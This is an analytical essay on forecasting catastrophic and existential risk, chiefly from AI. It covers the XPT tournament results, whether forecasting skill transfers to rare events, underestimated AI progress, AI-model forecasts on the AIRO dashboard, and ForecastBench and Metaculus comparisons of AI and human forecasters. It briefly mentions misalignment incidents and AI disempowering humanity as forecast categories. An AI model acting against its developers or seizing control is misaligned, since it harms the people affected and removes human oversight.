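It isn't clear which answer was closer to what people believed, or whether they believed anything definite. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and people may have anchored on the examples. Testing each format with and without examples would separate the two effects. The follow-up also covered only the public. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants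 less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect one ten-thousandth as large would still change a forecast by a factor of 60.

The wording of a question affects even experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the probability of an AI milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. The two formats should yield consistent answers, but the researchers' answers differed by format on every prediction question, so the paper averaged the two.

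Odds are not always the better format. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports an experiment in which, contrary to earlier research, people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. But the experiment was about reading forecasts, and people who make them may respond differently.

Noise in a forecaster's reports can worsen their score more than a consistent error. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes 1% but reports 10% half the time and 0.1% the other half, depending on how the question is asked. Their expected Brier score is about 0.004 worse than if they always reported 1%. That penalty is roughly 50 times the penalty for always reporting 0.1%, or about three times under the logarithmic score. An evaluator might conclude that this forecaster understands the risk less well than someone who always understates it tenfold.

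Karger and colleagues suggest two ways to get steadier numbers. One is to fix the probability and ask for the quantity, such as the number of deaths the forecaster thinks has only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. Some evidence suggests that this format is more reliable for ordinary quantities such as exchange rates. The other is to break a catastrophe into a chain of conditional steps, each likely enough for people to judge. Four steps at 32% each multiply to about 1%, while four at 18% each multiply to about 0.1%.

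Splitting a catastrophe into steps also makes it easier to tell the two forecasters apart. If the true chance of a step is 32%, the expected evidence for 32% over 18% reaches 20 to 1 after about 53 questions, instead of the 213 needed to tell 1% from 0.1% directly. But evaluators can score later steps only when the earlier ones have happened, so they will have the fewest cases for the last steps before a catastrophe.

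Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposed testing how well top forecasters judge tiny probabilities in simulated worlds where the true values are known, and checking whether their answers contradict one another. They also planned to ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. In a comment, Stan Pinsent suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and the exact number afterwards. Vasco Grilo commented that the XPT counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than about 5,000 people survived, and guessed that many forecasters were really imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99% of the population. A 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 of 8 billion people alive, so a forecaster could have a stable probability in mind but for a different event from the one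 the XPT defined.

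## Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over to catastrophe?

Catastrophes are too rare to compare forecasters on them directly, so people usually judge forecasters by their records on other questions. The argument is roughly that some people are consistently better at forecasting than others, that forecasting a catastrophe takes the same abilities as forecasting an election or a price, and that scores measure those abilities even when the probabilities are very low. If so, people with good records deserve more weight when they estimate the risk of catastrophe. This argument requires transfer, which means that skill on one kind of question carries over to another.

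People already use forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions as a reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes its estimates of future biological catastrophe from the XPT and treats them as "the gold standard", noting that about half the participants were superforecasters with good records on short-term questions. It adds that the forecasts aren't necessarily correct, since superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially.

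### How stable forecasting skill is

There is good evidence that some people are consistently better forecasters than others. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament funded by the US intelligence community. In the first season, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions. Their accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40 with their accuracy on the other 94, depending on the accuracy measure. In the second season, with 547 paid participants and 398 questions, the correlation was 0.54 to 0.60.

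These correlations are moderate but still large enough to be useful. With a correlation of 0.4, someone at the 84th percentile in the first half of a season would be expected to place at about the 66th in the second half. With 0.6, it would be about the 73rd. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to people who had been accurate earlier, the crowd's average Brier score on 64 later questions improved from 0.271 to 0.238 (on the 0-to-2 version of the score). After as few as 20 questions had resolved, past accuracy and activity also predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence and thinking style did.

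But the questions in the second season stayed open for 87 days on average, and they were all of the same general type. The study shows that people who forecast world events well in the spring will probably do so again in the autumn. It didn't test whether they would also forecast unprecedented events decades away well.

The case that scores measure skill at very low probabilities is much weaker. Superforecasters earned their status on much more likely events, so even an excellent record can contain almost no evidence about whether a forecaster's 0.1% forecast should have been 1%.

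### What the XPT participants forecast

It is harder to test whether forecasting a catastrophe takes the same abilities as forecasting ordinary events. The most relevant evidence comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran partly to find out whether people who are accurate on short-term questions tend to hold particular views about long-term risk. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects related to existential risk made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

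Participants first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts in online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in teams that combined the two. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, they instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. They come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

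| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. The ratio is smaller for extinction from any cause by 2100. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave that a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%.

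The two groups' priorities differed less than one would expect from these numbers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind, and that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think the second finding fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when embarrassing feedback is far away. That may be true, but people who expect the danger to come from AI systems that don't exist yet would produce the same pattern without any bias. Skeptics also made long-run forecasts with no prospect of early feedback.

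Participants who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons higher, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general outlook. Knowledge of AI alone would not explain this pattern, though someone could reasonably believe that all these dangers share a cause, such as weak international cooperation.

The experts were also an unusual sample. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The 3% is the median forecast of about 30 people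 willing to spend months on the question, and AI experts in general might have given a different answer.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The institute summarizes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

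Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

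Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

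The success of the no-change rule is a problem for ranking catastrophe forecasts by past accuracy alone. The rule did at least as well as the typical superforecaster on these questions, yet it gives human extinction a probability of zero. That zero isn't evidence that the risk is low, because the rule would give the same answer however great the danger was. To trust a person's estimate more than the rule's, we need a reason beyond their score, such as evidence that they understand how a catastrophe could happen.

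The institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

### Why this doesn't prove that skill fails to transfer

These correlations show that neither side of the argument about AI risk was more accurate on ordinary questions, but not whether skill on those questions transfers to catastrophe questions. Testing that would require measuring forecasters' accuracy on both kinds of question, and the XPT had only their beliefs about catastrophe.

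Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1%. Two forecasters who are accurate on ordinary questions estimate it at 0.5% and 2%, and two who are inaccurate estimate it at 0.02% and 50%. The accurate pair is much closer to the truth, so their skill has carried over. But both pairs have a geometric mean of 1%, so accuracy on ordinary questions has no correlation with whether an estimate is high or low.

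If accuracy on ordinary questions carried over strongly to catastrophe, and the true risk were far above or far below most participants' estimates, then more accurate participants should have given estimates closer to the truth, and accuracy would have correlated with estimated risk. The correlations were near zero, which is some evidence that these two conditions don't both hold.

These results are not strong evidence that forecasting skill is unrelated to AI risk estimates, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. Suppose scores on these questions were about as reliable as scores from half a season of the geopolitical tournament, and the true correlation between skill and AI risk estimates was 0.2. The observed correlation would then average only 0.13 to 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation must be above about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the analysis would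 miss a real relationship of this size at least about half the time.

The participants also varied much less in skill than the general public, which makes correlations harder to detect. If skill varied half as much among them as among the public, a correlation of 0.3 in the public would fall to about 0.16 in the tournament. Including the public survey would widen the range of skill but add little evidence, because the public's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depended heavily on how the institute asked the question.

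The gap between the two groups is better evidence that there are limits to how far accuracy carries over. They were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions, yet their median probabilities of AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. These differ by a factor of about eight, so whatever the true probability is, at least one median is wrong by a factor of 2.8 or more. A group can therefore have a record as good as theirs and still be wrong about extinction by more than a factor of two.

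Other forecasters with good records have given higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters, so people can cite accurate forecasters for either a low or a higher estimate. In 2023, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 1.9%, according to Hadshar, five times the superforecasters' median. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety had both done very well in Scott Alexander's forecasting competitions, and that both gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that this sample is tiny and may be cherry-picked.

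It still makes sense to discount forecasts from people with bad records. Anyone who forecasts as badly as the average member of the public did on the XPT questions probably misjudges evidence in general, and is unlikely to forecast catastrophe any better. But the accuracy data provide almost no help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

More data from the same tournament will arrive slowly and may not change this. In 2022, before the tournament, Karger and colleagues warned that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament had 45 shorter-run indicators, and the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on them, according to a passage of the report quoted by a commenter. When those questions resolve, they will show who is more accurate, but probably not which view of AI risk is correct.

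The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. If AI hasn't killed a tenth of humanity by then, that outcome will have been only 0.3% more probable under the superforecasters' median forecast than under the experts'. A question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists could be more informative. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but only on the speed of AI progress, not on its danger.

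### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is the closest subject to AI catastrophe on which many forecasts have already resolved. It is also much closer to geopolitics than AI catastrophe is. If superforecasters' skill doesn't fully carry over from geopolitics to AI progress, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to AI catastrophe.

The XPT participants greatly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

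| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are far from independent. If they amounted to a single piece of evidence, they would favor the experts by only about 2 to 1 at the low end and 4 to 1 at the high end.

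Later forecasts had similar problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Some of the largest misses are:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
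| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

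The greatest surprise was in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that only that summer, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe was closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

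Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

Todd attributes his own errors to two more ordinary mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread gains at low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. If so, skill at forecasting AI benchmarks depends heavily on knowing how benchmarks behave, which a superforecaster can learn but wouldn't have learned from forecasting geopolitics.

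### Boldness and the forecasts that held

The boldest forecasters look best on a list of surprises because, as in the forecaster's dilemma, the list leaves out predicted advances that never came. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but to judge his skill we would also need to know what else he predicted with similar confidence.

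The XPT's climate questions show how much the results depend on which outcomes we look at. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

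The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did on all four AI results and both of these climate questions. They therefore look better on AI, where progress was fast, and worse on climate technology, where it was slow. Since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, the superforecasters must have offset their less accurate AI forecasts with more accurate ones on other questions.

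Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. He had written that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". These forecasts never appear on lists of surprises, although anyone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2026 would have been wrong. Todd also thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading labs' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

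The boldest forecasters have not always been closest either. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

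Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times the forecast, which is a fairly large error for such a short forecast.

The best protection against picking out surprises is to use sets of questions fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports one example, a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. The respondents were much more worried about AI than most people. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

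The survey respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted a score of 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was too high for one programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%) and too low for a test of computer use (60% against 72.6%) and a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). So a group that worried about AI could forecast its progress fairly well. Within the group, neither side was clearly more accurate, again. Those who expected such AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

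The same respondents did worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", and the question resolved as yes. This is probably the closest of all these questions to catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, many respondents hadn't expected models to give people without expertise meaningful help in creating such threats.

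An older survey shows no consistent bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 12 of those milestones and found that the researchers had been too early on six and too late on six. Only one result was outside their 90% range, about what good calibration would produce. The article calls this accuracy "mind-boggling", though with reservations. One reason for caution is that the answers depended on the question's format.

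Even after allowing for selective lists, recent forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's capabilities. The XPT's organizers wrote their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and all four headline AI results beat the forecasts by a wide margin. In the nine months to spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A single upward revision could be a reasonable response to news, but repeated revisions in the same direction would suggest that the panels are reacting too slowly.

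### How much faster progress changes the risk

It is tempting to conclude that because superforecasters underestimated AI progress, they must have underestimated AI risk by a similar amount. The XPT's organizers asked a question that helps to check this. In a survey after the tournament, they asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070 and then to give the probability of human extinction. Hadshar gives the medians:

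| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the earlier medians because only some participants answered the later survey.)

The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadruples when they assume AGI, so their views on AI progress do matter. But the experts' estimate also triples. The experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives, and we can't tell who is right about that from forecasters' errors about the speed of progress.

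The gap between experts and superforecasters narrows when the forecast covers more years after AGI arrives. By 2200, the experts' median is only about 2.3 times the superforecasters'. If AGI arrived around 2030 instead of just before 2070, there would be many more years with AGI before 2100, and superforecasters might give a figure between 1% and 3%. The record of underestimating AI could therefore justify raising their original estimate to several times its size. It gives little support for a figure such as 25%, which is far above both groups' medians even when they assume AGI.

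Participants' written arguments also concerned matters that benchmarks don't test. Skeptics argued that killing millions of people in remote places would be difficult, and expected governments to regulate AI and keep it out of critical systems. Worried participants replied that people would hand over control because AI was more efficient, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. A forecaster who predicted every FrontierMath score correctly could still be wrong about all these matters.

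*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes a related argument about people with excellent records on AI. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves, then agents, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political and cultural forecasts were much less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs, and has said he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views. *AI 2027* likewise has China centralizing its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

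This is mostly one person's record, and Nardo compares different questions without adjusting for difficulty. But Nardo's explanation is plausible. Forecasters did well on capabilities by extending trends that are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. They have no such trend to extend when predicting how the public will respond to a serious AI accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

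Superforecasters may have an advantage on geopolitical questions, where they earned their records, while AI specialists may be better at judging how capable AI becomes and what could go wrong with it. A forecast of catastrophe has to combine both kinds of knowledge, and a good record in one area may make a forecaster overconfident about the other.

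## AI models that forecast AI catastrophe

An AI model can read about both geopolitics and AI research in a few minutes, so it might combine the two better than most people do. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a public dashboard. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents these forecasts as a supplement to human ones. The models can cover many outcomes, dates and levels of severity without fatigue, and they make new forecasts every week.

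### How the outlook works

AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of their four probabilities.

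The main question is whether AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models also forecast catastrophes of that size from any cause, and the disempowerment of humanity through AI, over periods from six months to the rest of the century.

For smaller harms, AIRO covers the cumulative damage from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents (cases where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions). Deaths, illness and economic damage all count toward each threshold. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That equates one death with $2.2 million, so a series of expensive cyberattacks could cross the threshold without killing anyone.

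AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. In September 2026 the models' median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

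This doesn't show that faster progress would cause the extra risk. A high score might also reflect weak regulation, which could itself raise the risk. Alexander also reports that about a year before his November 2026 essay, the institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is testing causal forecasts with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can replay a game from the same position with only one thing changed.

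### What the models forecast

For 2050 and 2100, the models give much higher probabilities than the institute's own expert panel. Their forecasts are closest to those of the AI experts in the XPT. The table gives median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more, though the exact wording varied:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
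| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5% for the models and 4.2% for the panel. Subtracting the median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe leaves 2.5% and 2.2%. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but nearly all of the disagreement seems to be about AI.

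The median forecast for 2050 was 6%, but Opus 5 gave only 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, and for the median to be 6%, the other two models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was alone at the low end. If Fable 5.1 had also given 1.5%, the median would have been between 3% and 4.5%.

The resemblance to the XPT experts may be a coincidence or the result of similar reasoning. The models may also be repeating published estimates, which they can find with a web search and which were probably in their training data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives some reason to suspect this. The middle 90% of its 241 models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70% on the same question. Those models had no web access, yet 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters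 or similar sources. The study concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Agreement among AIRO's models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had studied the question separately.

In that study, more expensive models also gave higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough proxy for capability, so selecting the highest-scoring models may also tend to select higher estimates. Almost half of the variation among single answers was noise that appeared when the same model answered again with the same settings. Averaging five runs cut that share to about 15%. Unless AIRO averages repeated runs, a small change on the dashboard from one week to the next may be noise.

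Waiting for outcomes will not show whether the models or the panel are closer to the truth. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, that result will have been only about 4% more probable under the panel's forecast than under the models'. Weekly runs produce 52 forecasts a year for each question, but they add little evidence because they concern nearly the same events. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore points to accuracy on other questions. An AI model has matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, and the institute regards this as some reason to think that AI systems may now forecast as well as anyone.

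### How ForecastBench scores forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer these for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms, which need only one forecast each. In the first comparison, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model.

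Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, and a raw Brier score would favor whoever got the easy ones. The benchmark therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the formula for market questions. The adjusted score is

D = average of (forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due).

A negative D means that the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard converts it to an index where higher is better:

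index = 100 × (1 − √(C + D)),

where C is the market's own average Brier score, 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on questions where the market averaged 0.1003, so their D is −0.0173 and their index 75.6. Nothing a forecaster reports can change the market's score, so the adjustment leaves the incentive for honesty intact. Dataset questions have no market price, and there the benchmark estimates difficulty from forecasters' results. The overall score is the plain average of the two halves.

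The index is misleading for comparisons over time. Between April and August 2026, a rise in C lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points, even though their forecasts and D stayed the same.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For two entries from xAI and one from Google DeepMind, the figure is 14–16%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

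Failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one, especially with such a small human record. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, and the 95% interval for their lead over the market ran from 0.002 to 0.035. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### A human baseline from 2024

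Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were compared with human forecasts made two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the human scores do come from a single round in July 2024. The 39 superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Using the median of their answers recovers some of the advantage of a team, though probably not all of it.

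Because the baseline is old, people and AI systems also answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus found a flaw in this adjustment. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is uncertain, so a set with many uncertain questions could make whoever answered it look better than they are. But this part of the objection matters little in practice, because correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

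It is less clear how well superforecasters would do now. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026, but its results may be hard to interpret. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the round may partly compare AI systems with people who use them. (De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.)

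### Forecasting with the market price in hand

ForecastBench gives forecasters each market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system can therefore get a respectable score by repeating the price.

Dominus calculates that purely copying the market would have earned an index of 70.93 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher, but three quarters of the leaderboard scored 70.93 or lower. In a stricter test of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

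Dominus says that the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the stricter test's adjusted score compares them with the price ten days later, which is more accurate and so harder to beat. This standard is fair for systems that can look up the latest price, but demanding for the rest.

Without the correction, both the superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) beat the market. Dominus defends these results by arguing that other people had singled out both forecasters in advance. This defense works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading the same leaderboard. The evidence that the best forecasters, human or AI, add information beyond the market price is decent but not strong.

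How models do without a market price matters more for AIRO, because no well-informed market prices an AI catastrophe in 2050. Few traders would tie up money for decades on a bet when they might die before collecting. The nearest substitute for a market price is the published expert estimates. On identical questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models reach an index of 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. AIRO's models would probably do much better because they have research tools that these baseline models lack.

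Market prices may also be less reliable on important subjects. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The study found good calibration overall, but systematic over- or underestimation "in highly consequential areas".

Forecasters can beat the market by treating likely events as certain, a habit that is dangerous when forecasting rare events. Good Judgment praises its superforecasters for putting a Federal Reserve rate cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, and if the market stood at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's by about 0.006. Had the Fed not cut, their penalty under the logarithmic score would have been infinite.

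### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and can discuss them with each other. Metaculus hides their forecasts so that bots can't copy them, as it explains in its analysis of the spring 2026 season. It picks the ten best bots using questions that the professionals don't answer, so that lucky results on the shared questions don't determine which bots are on the team.

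The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On average, they gave the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability, roughly the difference between 50.1% and 50%. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

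This is probably better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides. It also contradicts Good Judgment's July 2026 remark that Metaculus's professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which was no longer true of the spring season. But the result compares teams, not individuals. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

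One badly underestimated rare event would greatly widen such a small average gap. Suppose the bots gave 1% and the professionals 10% to something that then happened. The bots would lose 230 points on that question. Over 99 shared questions, as in the spring season, that would add 2.3 points to the average gap, more than the whole gap in either 2026 season.

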